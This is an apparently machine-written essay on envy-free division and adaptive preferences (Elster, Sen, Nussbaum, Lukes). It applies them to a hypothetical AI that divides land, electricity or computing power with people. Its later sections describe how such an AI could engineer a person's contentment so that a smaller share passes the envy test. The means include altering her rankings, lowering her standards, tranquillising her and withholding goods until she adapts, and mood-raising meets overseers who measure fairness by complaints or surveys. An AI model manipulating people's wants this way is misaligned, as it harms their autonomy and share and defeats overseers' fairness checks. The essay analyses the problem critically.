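# Adaptive preferences and engineered contentment in envy-free division between humans and AI

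## The envy test and the preferences it reads

Fair division is the study of how to split resources among parties who all have a claim on them and want different things. One of its best-known standards is envy-freeness, which means that no party would rather have another party's share. Economists developed the idea from the late 1960s, philosophers took it up as a test of equality, and researchers have since applied it to problems such as redrawing school districts and assigning students to courses.

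The envy test takes each party's preferences as given. This is usually an advantage, since nobody has to judge whether people want the right things. It becomes a problem when one party can change what another wants. An AI system might have this power if it shares land, energy or computing power with people and also advises them or selects what they read.

### Bundles, rankings and the definition

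A *bundle* is everything one party receives in a division. If there is land and electricity to divide, a bundle is some amount of land together with some amount of electricity. A *ranking* is the order in which a person places bundles, from worse to better, with ties possible. Write $A_i$ for party $i$'s bundle, and $\succeq_i$ for "stands at least as high in $i$'s ranking as". A division is *envy-free* if

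$$A_i \succeq_i A_j \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

A division is envy-free when every party ranks its own bundle at least as high as anyone else's. With two parties there are two comparisons, and with $n$ parties there are $n(n-1)$. Many authors write the condition with numbers. *Envy-free is fair enough* (Bartkowiak, 2026) writes it as $u_i(A_i) \ge u_i(A_j)$, where $u_i$ assigns a higher number to a bundle that $i$ ranks higher. Both sides use $u_i$, so party $j$'s function plays no part in party $i$'s comparison.

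The criterion is usually credited to the economist Duncan Foley, who proposed it in 1967. Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, a survey of the field, notes that Jan Tinbergen had already given it a few pages in 1953, after conversations with the physicist Ehrenfest, but that economists came to know it through Foley. Varian (1974), in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, studied the criterion together with *efficiency*. A division is efficient if no other possible division would move someone up in her own ranking without moving anyone else down in theirs. Early writers called a division "fair" if it was both envy-free and efficient.

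"Envy" is a technical term here and implies no emotion. Whether a person passes the test does not depend on her mood or on whether she resents her neighbour. Thomson admits that a neutral term such as "robustness under permutations" might be more accurate, and keeps "envy" only because it is the standard term.

Suppose that Ines and Tomas have 12 hectares of land and 12 units of electricity to divide. Ines would give up two units of electricity for one more hectare, while Tomas would give up two hectares for one more unit of electricity. We can record Ines's ranking of possible shares by counting 2 points for each hectare and 1 for each unit of electricity, and Tomas's by counting 1 for each hectare and 2 for each unit.

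| Ines's bundle | Tomas's bundle | Ines's points: own bundle / his | Tomas's points: own bundle / hers | Envy-free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 ha, 6 units | 6 ha, 6 units | 18 / 18 | 18 / 18 | Yes |
| 12 ha | 12 units | 24 / 12 | 24 / 12 | Yes |
| 9 ha | 3 ha, 12 units | 18 / 18 | 27 / 9 | Yes |
| 6 ha | 6 ha, 12 units | 12 / 24 | 30 / 6 | No |

Equal division always passes, since nobody can prefer an identical bundle, but it is wasteful here because both Ines and Tomas prefer the second division. The third division is efficient but only just passes, because with slightly less than nine hectares and no electricity, Ines would prefer Tomas's bundle. Many other divisions also pass. Every division that gives Ines between nine and twelve hectares and Tomas the rest is both envy-free and efficient, and the two have opposite interests in choosing among them.

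### No comparison of happiness

The points in the table show only how each person ranks the bundles, not how happy each bundle makes them. Multiplying all of Tomas's points by a thousand would leave every entry in the last column the same, because the test compares his points only with each other. Applying the test doesn't require knowing whether Ines is happier with her land than Tomas is with his electricity. Her *satisfaction level*, meaning how content she feels with her bundle, could be far below his in a division that passes.

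Other standards do need that comparison. Bartkowiak lists *equitability*, which requires all parties to get the same utility from their bundles, so Tomas's numbers have to be on the same scale as Ines's. He contrasts an intrapersonal judgement ("I would not prefer your bundle over mine") with an interpersonal one ("You are better off than I am").

A technical result in Thomson's survey shows how little the envy test depends on satisfaction. Two divisions can leave every party equally well off by her own ranking, yet one can be envy-free and the other not. The test's result changes because the other person holds a different bundle in each division.

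It is less clear whether people judge fairness this way. Bartkowiak reports laboratory experiments by Herreiner and Puppe (2009), in which two or three participants bargained over objects under time pressure. Efficiency and a dislike of unequal outcomes best explained the agreements. Envy-freeness had some influence, mainly where the other criteria failed to single out a fair outcome. The experimenters had assigned the participants their preferences and paid them in money, so nobody took home an object they wanted less than someone else's. That probably weakened the effect of envy-freeness, and the experiments provide little evidence about how people divide things they care about.

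### The equal-income market

The standard way to find a division that passes the envy test and wastes nothing is a market in which everybody starts with the same budget. Economists call the result a Walrasian equilibrium from equal division; a plainer name is *equal-income market*.

Ines and Tomas each get 60 tokens, which are worthless except for buying land and electricity. An auctioneer announces a price for each good, and each of them names the bundle they like best among those they can afford. At first, land is 15 tokens a hectare and electricity is 5 tokens a unit. Land is so expensive that even Ines does better with electricity, so both ask for 12 units. Only 12 units are available in total, and nobody wants the land. The auctioneer lowers the price of land to 5 tokens a hectare and asks again. Ines now spends all her tokens on 12 hectares of land, and Tomas spends all of his on 12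 units of electricity. Nothing is left over, so the prices *clear the market* and the trades go through.

The outcome is envy-free because everyone could have afforded everyone else's bundle. Tomas's 12 units cost 60 tokens, and Ines had 60 tokens. She could have bought what he has but chose something else, so she ranks her own bundle at least as high. In general, let $p$ be the list of prices and $b$ the common budget. Party $i$ picks $A_i$, the bundle she ranks highest among those costing at most $b$ at prices $p$. Party $j$'s bundle $A_j$ also costs at most $b$, so $A_i \succeq_i A_j$. The argument requires equal budgets and common prices, but it holds whatever the rankings contain and wherever they came from.

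Thomson sets out fairly standard conditions under which market-clearing prices exist: people prefer more to less, and they rank a mixture of two equally good bundles at least as high as either one. Varian showed that without the second condition, a division that is both envy-free and efficient may not exist, and the same can happen when people produce goods and differ in how productive they are.

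The method has been tested on course assignment. The Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania used to assign MBA students to courses through an auction with artificial points. Budish and Kessler (2014), whose work Bartkowiak describes, tested a replacement that gives students nearly equal budgets, computes prices for the courses, and assigns each student her favourite schedule within her budget. The replacement significantly reduced envy among the students.

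### Dworkin's auction

In 1981 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin built a theory of equality around this market. When the journal *Economics and Philosophy* published Varian's reply in 1985, the *Editors' Note* pointed out that Dworkin's ideal relies heavily on the work of Foley and Varian.

Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors who wash up with no belongings on an uninhabited island rich in resources. They want to divide the resources equally, and they agree on what he called the envy test, under which a division is not equal if, once it is complete, anyone "would prefer someone else's bundle of resources to his own bundle". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* describes the procedure. An auctioneer gives each survivor the same number of tokens, sorts the island's resources into lots, and proposes a price for each lot. The survivors bid within their budgets,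 and the auctioneer adjusts the prices until every lot has exactly one buyer.

Dworkin wanted the auction as well as the test because he thought the test was too weak by itself. Some divisions pass it and still look unfair. In the table above, the division passes whether Ines ends up with nine hectares or twelve. Clayton (2000), in *The Resources of Liberal Equality*, therefore treats the test only as a necessary condition of equal shares.

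Auction prices add to the bare envy test a measure of what other people give up when someone takes a share, which economists call opportunity cost. *Dworkin's Auction* (2023), a set of Pomona College course notes, gives the example of a tiny apartment in Manhattan that could be equal in value to a large ranch in Wyoming because so many more people want the apartment. On Dworkin's view, the two owners have equal shares, even though one has much more of what he wants than the other.

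Clayton finds two attractions in letting preferences decide. First, the test identifies disadvantages of circumstance. If Ann and Beth have the same goals and Ann has the better land, both would rather be in Ann's position, so the test shows an inequality. Second, it leaves room for different ambitions. Someone who chooses poorly paid work in the service of others, and would not swap her job and income for a banker's, isn't worse off than the banker in any sense that calls for compensation, and no official has to decide which life is better. The political philosopher Tom Parr has also defended this reliance on a person's own ranking.

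A person who wants little and receives little has no complaint under the envy test if she would not trade her share for anyone else's. Dworkin's theory corrects for differences in natural ability and external resources, but not for differences in preferences. That is easy to accept when her preferences are her own, but harder when they are *adaptive preferences*, which she holds because her options are limited.

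In *Dworkin's auction*, Joseph Heath (2004) argues that Dworkin wrongly suggests that envy-freeness and the auction are conceptually connected. He adds that Dworkin failed to see how idealized the conditions for his result are, and so had no right to conclude that equality creates a presumption in favour of markets.

The land and electricity example supports the first point. If Ines has 20 tokens and Tomas has 100 in the same auction, the market clears with six hectares for Ines and everything else for Tomas, and she would much rather have his bundle. So an auction alone doesn't guarantee an envy-free division. If she has 30 tokens and he has 90, she gets nine hectares, which is the third division in the table. That division passes the envy test even though he had three times her budget, so equal budgets aren't necessary for envy-freeness. But equal budgets at common prices always lead to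 an envy-free division, whatever the parties want. Heath's objection doesn't affect that result. It does mean that someone can accept the envy test and reject the auction, or distrust the test and still see some point in equal budgets.

### An AI that can change what people want

Suppose an AI system with the same ranking takes Tomas's place. The AI is also the *allocator*, the party that makes or steers the division. On the face of it, the envy test suits this case fairly well. The AI's ranking is the order of bundles that its objective implies. The test never compares the AI's satisfaction with a human's, so nobody has to settle whether the AI feels anything.

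Thomson cites a result due to Varian and to Feldman and Kirman that in an efficient division at least one party envies nobody. If two parties each preferred the other's bundle, they could swap and both gain, so the division would not have been efficient. An allocator that looks after its own share is unlikely to be the envious party, so whether the division passes the envy test depends almost entirely on how Ines ranks the two bundles.

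Suppose the AI may choose any division that passes the envy test. While Ines keeps her original ranking, the passing division that is best for the AI leaves her nine hectares. But the AI may also be able to influence her ranking. If she comes to care nothing for electricity, six hectares and no electricity will pass, and if she comes to want only one hectare, one hectare will pass. This is *engineered contentment*, in which one party deliberately causes another to accept a smaller share.

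Ines would envy the AI in both of these divisions under her *earlier preferences*, the ranking she had before the AI influenced her, but she envies nobody under her *current preferences*. The formula includes one ranking for each person but not the time at which they hold it.

Changing a preference is different from misreporting one, and economists have studied misreporting much more. Any procedure that relies on what people say they want gives them a reason to misreport it. Bartkowiak notes that Wharton's old points auction encouraged students to bid strategically, and a seminar at Pomona College found the same weakness in Dworkin's auction. The equal-income market also has this weakness. Suppose that Ines, with her original ranking and 60 tokens, pretends that a unit of electricity is worth one and a half hectares to her. The market now clears at 4 tokens a hectare and 6 tokens a unit,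 and she gets all 12 hectares and two units of electricity. If she had bid honestly, she would have received only the 12 hectares, and the two units would have gone to Tomas.

Among the questions one should ask about any rule of division, Thomson distinguishes whether the rule responds appropriately when preferences change from whether it gives people an incentive to report their tastes accurately.

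An allocator could exploit either. The AI might falsely record that Ines has no use for electricity and assign her six hectares on that basis. The division would pass the envy test according to her recorded preferences, but Ines would still want electricity and would trade her bundle for the AI's if offered the swap. A better way of eliciting preferences would expose the error. If the AI has instead changed Ines so that she really has no use for electricity, the record is correct. She would see no reason to swap, and better elicitation would only confirm the result.

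## Adaptive preferences in Elster, Sen and Nussbaum

If an AI has changed Ines so that she no longer wants electricity, her acceptance of a smaller share is sincere. Philosophers and social scientists studied people who sincerely accept very little, mostly poor people and people living under someone else's authority, long before anyone raised the question about AI. The usual term, *adaptive preference*, comes from the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about similar cases. Elster objects to how the preference came about, Sen to treating contentment as evidence that a person is doing well, and Nussbaum to what people end up accepting.

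### Elster and the fox

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes tells himself that they are sour. Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, used the story against utilitarianism, the view that a society should choose whatever best satisfies people's wants. A utilitarian sees no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, because he doesn't want them. But the fox stopped wanting them because he was convinced that he would never get them. Elster concludes that it is hard to justify keeping the grapes from him by appealing to his preferences, since being denied the grapes produced those preferences. He opened a chapter of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) with the same argument.

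The envy test has the same problem. Suppose a crow gets the grapes and the fox has really come to think them worthless. He would not swap his share for the crow's, so the division passes.

Elster calls the process *adaptive preference formation*. Wanting many things one can't have is hard to live with, and people can lose interest in what is out of reach without deciding to. Elster says the change happens "behind my back". He compares it to what the psychologist Leon Festinger called the reduction of cognitive dissonance, in which people relieve the tension between their attitudes and circumstances when the two conflict.

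Elster spends much of his paper distinguishing this process from others that look like it. Suppose a woman fails to get a promotion she badly wanted. She might tell herself that her superiors fear her ability, which is wishful thinking, because she has misread her situation. She might conclude that the top job wasn't worth having anyway, which is adaptation, because she has changed her view of the job. Or she might notice that she is frustrated, understand why, and set about making a good life out of the leisure her present job allows, which Elster calls *character planning*.

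Character planning, unlike adaptation, is deliberate. The person acts on a second-order desire, meaning a desire about what to desire, and Elster finds the idea in the Stoics, the Buddhists and Spinoza. He thinks the two also tend to have different results. A man in a less than perfect marriage may dwell on the faults of the women who rejected him, which is adaptation, or cultivate the good points of the woman who accepted him, which is character planning. Both relieve his frustration, but only the second gives him more to enjoy. Adaptation also tends to overshoot, so that people want even less than they could have had. These are only tendencies, and Elster says that in general one can tell the two apart only by looking at how the want formed.

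Elster borrows an example from Sen to separate adaptation from learning. A farm labourer earns less than he would in a factory but prefers to stay in the countryside. Sen had pointed out in 1975 that someone who is reluctant to move at first won't necessarily go on disliking the city. Suppose the labourer moves and comes to prefer the city. He may have found out what city life is like, or he may have resigned himself to it. Elster's test is to send him back. If he only adapted, he will come to prefer the countryside again, whereas moving back won't by itself undo a preference he formed by learning. Elster admits that the test is not conclusive, since addiction also produces preferences that are hard to reverse. The distinction matters to him because he thinks preferences based on experience of both lives should count for more than the ones people started with.

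In *precommitment*, a person restricts her own options to protect something she already wants. Some couples, for example, marry so that neither can leave on a whim. Their wish to stay together comes before the restriction and explains it, whereas in adaptation the restriction comes first. Precommitment can turn into adaptation if the couple later want to stay together only because leaving has become so difficult.

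### Autonomy and satisfaction

If adaptation makes people content, it isn't obvious why anyone should object to it. Elster answers with a stylised version of the Industrial Revolution in Britain. Before industrialisation, people prefer their society to an industrial one. Once they live in an industrial society, they prefer it to the old one and would prefer a still richer one. Their wants have also grown faster than their means, so they are less satisfied than before.

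A utilitarian who knows only how people rank the societies can't recommend either one, because people preferred the old society before industrialisation and the new one after it. A utilitarian who can measure and add up satisfaction has to recommend the old society. Elster finds that unacceptable because industrialisation has freed these people from adaptive preferences, and he thinks a gain in *autonomy*, meaning wants that are one's own, must sometimes outweigh a loss of satisfaction. He doesn't want social problems solved by handing out tranquillisers or by people tranquillising themselves through adaptation.

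The new frustration might come from unrealistic expectations of getting ahead rather than from higher wants, and a utilitarian could dismiss frustration that rests on irrational beliefs. Elster replies to this objection but says he is not fully confident in his replies.

Like the first utilitarian, the envy test uses only rankings. If a division fails the test under Ines's earlier preferences but passes under her current ones, the test therefore gives no reason to follow one set rather than the other.

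Elster's argument depends on autonomy, which he could not define. In *Sour Grapes* he treats it as a "mere residual", whatever is left after setting aside the wants that formed in known bad ways. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that this is circular, since we would need to know what autonomy is to explain why those ways are bad. He also finds Elster's line between adaptation and character planning unclear. If adaptation were bad simply because it is unconscious, ordinary hunger would threaten autonomy too. Appealing to second-order desires doesn't clarify the line either. In an example Colburn takes from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, a wife wants to be perfectly obedient and therefore unconsciously suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. A second-order desire has shaped her wants, but she has hardly planned her character. Colburn proposes instead that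 adaptation undermines autonomy because it involves influences of which the person is necessarily unaware.

### The no-reversal condition

We can seldom observe how a want formed, so Elster looked for signs of adaptation in the preferences themselves. His formal condition concerns what happens when a person's *feasible set*, the set of options open to her, changes from $S_1$ to $S_2$. Write $x \succ_{S_1} y$ if she strictly prefers $x$ to $y$ while her options are $S_1$, and likewise for $S_2$. Elster suggests, "quite tentatively", that if her preferences are autonomous, there should be no $x$ and $y$ for which

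$$x \succ_{S_1} y \quad \text{and} \quad y \succ_{S_2} x.$$

Here $x$ and $y$ can be any options, including ones she doesn't have. The condition lets a strict preference turn into a tie, or a tie into a strict preference. Elster finds neither change suspicious, because people have no need for fine distinctions among things they can no longer get, and they may need new distinctions among things that have just become available. He does find a complete reversal suspicious, since a fox who preferred raspberries to strawberries has no reason to prefer strawberries just because the grapes turned out to be out of reach.

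Elster gives the example of a free civilian who would rather be free than be a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. He then ends up in the camp, where he can only be a prisoner or a guard.

| | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| While free | Free civilian | Prisoner | Guard |
| In the camp | Guard | Free civilian | Prisoner |

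He used to rank a guard's life below both a prisoner's and a free one, and now he ranks it above both, so two strict preferences have reversed. If he had instead come to think a prisoner's life no worse than a free one, and still ranked both above a guard's, Elster would have seen "a truly Stoic mastery of self".

Elster gives another sign that a want isn't adaptive in his discussion of freedom. If a person wants to do something, is free to do it, is free not to do it, and knows all this, then necessity did not shape her want, though he notes that other disreputable mechanisms may have. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin had argued that being free can't just mean being able to do what one wants, because then a ruler could make people free by conditioning them out of the desires he had decided not to satisfy. Elster agrees that satisfying wants conditioned in this way is no measure of freedom.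 He says the same of wants that adapted without the person's awareness, but not of wants that people consciously shaped to fit what they can get.

### Sen on contentment as evidence

Economists often judged how well people were doing by how happy they were or how far they had fulfilled their desires. Sen objected in 1985 that such measures can miss hardship that people have adapted to. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, quotes his point that someone who is "ill-fed, undernourished, unsheltered and ill" can still score well if she has learned to have "realistic" desires and to take "pleasure in small mercies".

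According to Sen, people's sense of what is feasible affects both what they "dare to desire" and what they are "pained not to get". A person who has given up hope of a proper house may therefore not list it among her unfulfilled desires or report much distress about lacking it, so she looks better off on both measures. Sen concluded that neither happiness nor desire-fulfilment should be the measure of wellbeing.

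This holds however the adjustment came about. A destitute woman might deliberately train herself to want little, as the Stoics advised. Elster would call that character planning and would not object to it on grounds of autonomy. But her contentment would still be poor evidence of how she was doing, because she would remain ill and without shelter. Sen's remark about the farm labourer similarly concerned how much weight a policymaker should give to a wage gap as a sign of the labourer's preference, when that preference may reflect only the life he has had so far.

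How often people adapt in this way is uncertain. Robeyns describes an analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study in which Tania Burchardt found that people's aspirations depended on their socio-economic background. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. That fits Sen's account, but it would also fit a simpler one in which poorer teenagers want the education as much as anyone and expect to give up more for it. In a 2009 review of the evidence from development studies, David Clark found only limited support for the adaptation argument and said the evidence was hard to interpret.

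The envy test avoids part of Sen's objection because it doesn't use satisfaction levels. But Sen's remark about what people dare to desire applies to rankings as well as to satisfaction. If a lifetime of going without has taught someone to rank a small bundle as high as a large one, her lack of envy is little evidence that she has enough.

### Nussbaum on what people come to accept

Nussbaum (2000), in *Women and Human Development*, starts from the lives of particular women in India. One of them, Vasanti, stayed for years with an abusive husband. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but she seems to have regarded it as part of a woman's lot, and it had not occurred to her that he was violating her rights. She eventually left him and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police.

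Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion, but she did not complain. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework, and she accepted this too as just how things were. Nussbaum notes that Jayamma, unlike Vasanti, did not even seem to sense that she was being wronged.

Nussbaum also talked with severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government "consciousness-raising" programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they were petitioning the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They were also much more discontented, so the programme might have looked like a failure if judged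 by their satisfaction.

Nussbaum thinks that something is wrong with a preference for putting up with abuse, and that it should not have the same role in policy as a preference for protecting one's body. She judges preferences against a list of *central capabilities*, which are things every person should be able to do or be. The list includes bodily integrity.

Nussbaum derives the list from an independent philosophical argument. She places herself between two extreme views of how much people's existing preferences should count in politics, which she calls *subjective welfarism* and *platonism*. Subjective welfarism gives all existing preferences equal standing in political choices. It comes from respect for people, but it leaves no way to criticise an unjust institution that its victims have accepted. Jayamma's acceptance, for example, would count in favour of the kiln's wages. Platonism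 gives people's actual desires no role in showing what is good, so it would disregard the fact that the women in Andhra Pradesh are glad of the changes and would not choose to go back.

Many economists have tried to repair welfarism by counting only the preferences people would have if they were well informed, or would form under some fair procedure. Nussbaum expects the results of such methods to match much of her list, and she treats this as limited extra support for it. But she argues that the methods can't replace the list, because any procedure we could accept would have to contain so many values of its own that it would amount to a list.

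Nussbaum's approach invites the complaint that an outsider is telling poor women what to want. She replies in part that the political goal is capability, not functioning, so people must have the option but need not use it. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, notes that Sen's approach has the same safeguard, and says it avoids the problem only "to some extent". Her list gives a central place to choice and critical reasoning, and many people do not live that way.

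Critics have gone further and accused feminists of brainwashing women who already had their own ideas of what was right. The programme in Andhra Pradesh did set out to change what women wanted, so it would have been wrong if deliberate influence from outside were always wrong. Nussbaum can defend it because it left the women better able to look after their health. Elster could defend it only if the women had learned something. Their unwillingness to go back doesn't quite show that they had, because the farm labourer who has merely adapted to the city would also be unwilling to go back for as long as he lived there.

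Outsiders may also see adaptation where there is none. Robeyns reports the philosopher Serene Khader's warning that observers can mistake an external constraint for a fact about someone's psychology, or overlook a trade-off the person has made. Jayamma may have kept quiet at the kiln because she sensibly judged that protesting to her employer was useless, not because her preferences were deformed. Khader keeps the idea of adaptive preferences but defines them by both origin and result. On her definition, an adaptive preference is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, was formed under conditions bad for that flourishing, and is one we don't think the person would have formed under better conditions.

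### Lukes and Elster on power

Elster distinguishes the deliberate manipulation of wants from cases like the fable, in which nobody wanted the fox to dislike grapes. He explains why in a reply to the political sociologist Steven Lukes.

Lukes criticized a method that American political scientists had used to find out who held power. Robert Dahl studied disputed decisions in New Haven in the 1950s, such as those on urban renewal and school desegregation, and recorded whose preferences prevailed. Different groups won on different issues, so Dahl and his followers concluded that no single elite was in charge. But this method cannot record a loss for a group that never objects. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that power can also keep an issue from being raised, but under criticism they conceded that where there is no observable conflict, one has to assume that people really agree. Lukes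 (2005), in *Power*, the expanded edition of his 1974 book, questions this assumption because power may prevent conflict by securing people's consent. He holds that power is most effective when it is least observable.

In the 1974 passage that Elster quotes, Lukes says that A has power over B if A can get B to do what B does not want to do, but also if A can shape what B wants. He suggests that shaping wants is the "supreme exercise of power". In his view, control of information, the mass media and ordinary socialisation can all do this without the methods of *Brave New World*.

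Elster finds Lukes's passage ambiguous. It might mean that rulers deliberately give their subjects convenient desires, which Elster thinks is implausible. He follows Paul Veyne, a historian who studied authority in classical antiquity, in arguing that rulers can inspire attitudes that serve them only as long as they aren't trying to. Such devotion is essentially a by-product of other things rulers do. The same is true of love and spontaneity, which nobody can produce in another person by ordering them.

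Or Lukes might mean only that the subjects' desires are good for the rulers. Elster replies that this may be true but doesn't explain why the subjects have those desires. Unfulfilled longing would be dangerous for the rulers, but it would also be unbearable for the ruled, who give it up to spare themselves. They may even invent an ideology that justifies their oppression, but it doesn't follow that they invented the oppression itself or that the rulers invented the ideology.

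Elster rightly warns that an allocator's gain from someone's contentment doesn't prove that the allocator caused it. His claim that rulers cannot produce contentment on purpose is weaker. It is convincing about commands, but Lukes's examples were information and the media, and a person whose newspaper leaves out the alternatives may not notice that anyone is trying to influence her.

It is also unclear how much acceptance either theory has to explain. Lukes reproduces a list by the sociologist Charles Tilly of reasons why subordinates comply. The reasons include that they don't know their true interests, that they are resisting covertly, that they get something in return, and that they would lose too much by rebelling. Lukes thinks all of these play a part. He also discusses the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who doubts that delusion can explain much, because a whole population can't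 stay mistaken about its interests for long, even if a few people can. Przeworski thinks wage-earners accept capitalism as long as it lets them improve their material conditions.

### When someone produces the contentment on purpose

Elster's central point applies more strongly to engineered contentment than to the fox. Suppose the AI justifies giving Ines six hectares and no electricity by pointing out that she is indifferent to electricity. If it made her indifferent in order to keep more for itself, her ranking can't justify the division, because the AI's plan for the division produced the ranking. Elster doubts that rulers could do this to their subjects, but he condemns the deliberate manipulation of wants "out of hand" because it violates people's autonomy, and he adds that it may also leave them worse off.

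His methods for detecting adaptation are less useful here because they look for the effects of limited options. Ines may know that she could have electricity if she asked, and still turn it down because of what the AI did to her. She then passes the check for freedom to do otherwise, which rules out necessity as the cause of her preference but not manipulation. Checking for reversibility doesn't help much either, because an adapted labourer changes back when his surroundings do, but the AI may have changed Ines in a way that lasts.

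If we use the no-reversal condition to compare Ines's rankings before and after the AI's influence, it detects some changes but misses others. At first she ranked six hectares with twelve units of electricity (24 points) above seven hectares with none (14 points). Once she cares only about land, she ranks the seven hectares higher, which is a strict reversal, so the condition detects it. But if the AI makes her indifferent between all bundles, every strict preference becomes a tie, which the condition allows. Any division would then be envy-free for her, including one that gives her nothing. Elster admired a prisoner who could reach that kind of indifference by his own efforts, but the pattern of a person's preferences doesn't show whether the indifference came from her own efforts or someone else's.

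An allocator could also produce adaptation without directly altering Ines's mind, by cutting off her electricity and waiting until she stops missing it. She would adapt in the ordinary way, as the fox does, but the restriction would be part of a plan that relies on her adapting, so this too is engineered contentment. Elster's reply to Lukes doesn't cover this case. The longing Ines gives up would still be painful to her, as Elster says, but the allocator would have caused that pain and counted on her adapting to it.

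Sen's argument also applies to contentment engineered by an AI, because it does not depend on what caused the contentment. A person whom an AI has made content may be as ill and hungry as one who resigned herself to poverty, and her contentment is equally poor evidence of her well-being in both cases. Similarly, on Nussbaum's diagnosis, if the AI had persuaded Jayamma to accept the kiln's wages, they would be unjust for the same reasons. Both arguments therefore have a practical advantage when it is hard to trace who influenced whom.

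Sen and Nussbaum, however, were writing about serious deprivation. Before the AI influenced her, Ines would have envied it if she had received less than nine hectares. Now she accepts six. If she can live well on six, with good health and every capability on Nussbaum's list, Sen can point to no hidden hardship and Nussbaum to no missing capability, even though the AI has gained three hectares by changing what she wants.

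## What must change in a person for her envy to disappear

To get Ines to accept a smaller share, an AI could try to lift her mood, lower her expectations or change what she wants. Only some of these changes remove her envy in the technical sense, and which ones do depends on how her bundle differs from the AI's.

In the examples that follow, Ines and the AI divide 100 units of computing power and 100 hectares of land. A pair such as (10, 40) means 10 units of computing power and 40 hectares of land. The numbers are illustrative.

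### Contentment without a change in ranking

Suppose Ines has the bundle (10, 40), the AI has (90, 60), and she would rather have the AI's bundle. The AI tries to make her feel better about her life by praising her, steering her away from people who have more, and talking her into taking a mild tranquilliser. Her satisfaction rises from three out of ten to nine. But she would still swap her bundle for the AI's if she could, so she still envies the AI.

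Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq (2008), in *What good is happiness?*, a preliminary working paper, give a simple model of the difference. They write a person's satisfaction as

$$\sigma(f_i, R_i, A_i),$$

where $f_i$ describes her life, $R_i$ is her ranking of possible lives, and $A_i$ stands for the standards she judges her life by, which depend on her own past and on the people she compares herself with. If the AI lowers Ines's standards, it changes $A_i$ and she becomes more satisfied. The envy test uses only $R_i$, so its result stays the same.

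Their main example compares a typical Icelandic graduate, who has an income of $36,510 and a life expectancy of 81.5 years, with a typical person in Sierra Leone who never went to school and has an income of $806 and a life expectancy of 41.8 years. Suppose both have adapted to their circumstances and are equally satisfied. Both may still strongly prefer the Icelander's life. If they do, calling the two lives equally good because the satisfaction levels match would contradict both of them.

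Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, note that people often adapt to serious chronic illness and show high levels of happiness, which they count as a drawback of judging policies by happiness. According to *Adaptation and illness severity*, patients also tend to value their own state of health more highly than healthy people do when they imagine being in it. A patient who rates her condition highly may still want a cure, so these findings don't show that she has come to rank illness above health. But her ranking may have changed in other ways. Someone who can no longer run may come to care less about sport and more about chess, and a single satisfaction score can't distinguish this from a change in her standards.

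Fleurbaey and his co-authors tried to separate differences in standards from differences in priorities, using answers that 5,340 people gave to a Russian household survey in 2000. People with high standards tend to report less satisfaction whatever their circumstances, while people with different priorities give answers that depend more on some circumstances and less on others. Among respondents without higher education, the coefficient on self-assessed health was 0.276 for older people and 0.078 for the young, which suggests that health mattered less to young people when they judged their lives. The same approach could in principle show whether an AI had cheered Ines up or changed her priorities. But researchers must first decide which circumstances belong to a good life, and Fleurbaey and his colleagues admit that this is partly an ethical decision. For example, they left out marriage but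 acknowledge that one could argue for including it.

Contentment may stop people from complaining without removing their envy. *Multivariate Algorithmics for Eliminating Envy by Donating Goods* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2022) begins with a story about Zarah, who is responsible for a group of people who constantly complain about one another's screens, rooms and keyboards. She can't find an envy-free way to reallocate these things, so she gives a keyboard and a screen to an orphanage and moves one person's private fridge to a place where everybody can use it. This ends both the envy and the complaints.

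In the story, complaints are a reliable sign of envy. But if Zarah had counted only complaints, she could have stopped them just as well by making everybody cheerful, without moving a single screen or keyboard. Offering people a swap would have revealed any who still preferred someone else's share. An AI whose overseers judge fairness by complaints or satisfaction surveys only has to improve people's moods, whereas it has to change what people want if the overseers rely on people's rankings.

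### When the AI has more of everything

The AI's bundle of (90, 60) contains more of both goods than Ines's (10, 40). Thomson calls this *domination*, meaning that one party gets at least as much of every good as another and more of at least one. Anyone can check for it without knowing what the parties want. He notes that if people always prefer more, an envy-free division never contains domination. If Ines always prefers more, she must prefer the AI's bundle, which includes everything she has plus another 80 units of computing power and 20 hectares.

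So the AI can't remove her envy by changing how much she cares about one good relative to the other. If she cares mostly about land, the AI has 20 hectares more than she does, and if she cares mostly about computing power, it has 80 units more. Her envy would remain even if she could use the goods only in a fixed proportion, say one unit of computing power for every four hectares, because her bundle would be enough for 10 such sets and the AI's for 15.

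To remove her envy, the AI has to stop her wanting more. It could give her an ideal bundle, beyond which extra goods make things worse for her. Suppose she comes to rank bundles by

$$v(C, L) = -\left[(C-10)^2 + (L-40)^2\right],$$

where $C$ is computing power and $L$ is land. Her ideal bundle is (10, 40), which is exactly what she has. It scores 0, while the AI's bundle scores −6,800. She would now refuse to swap. If she were free to throw away whatever she didn't want, she could cut the AI's bundle down to (10, 40) and would be indifferent between the two, but she still wouldn't envy the AI.

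The AI could also make her indifferent. If she ranks all bundles equally, she won't envy the AI under any division. Indifference to a single good is enough only if the AI has no more than she does of the goods she still cares about. This condition held when Ines and the AI had six hectares each and the AI kept all the electricity. Here, if she lost all interest in computing power, she would still envy the AI because it has 60 hectares and she has 40.

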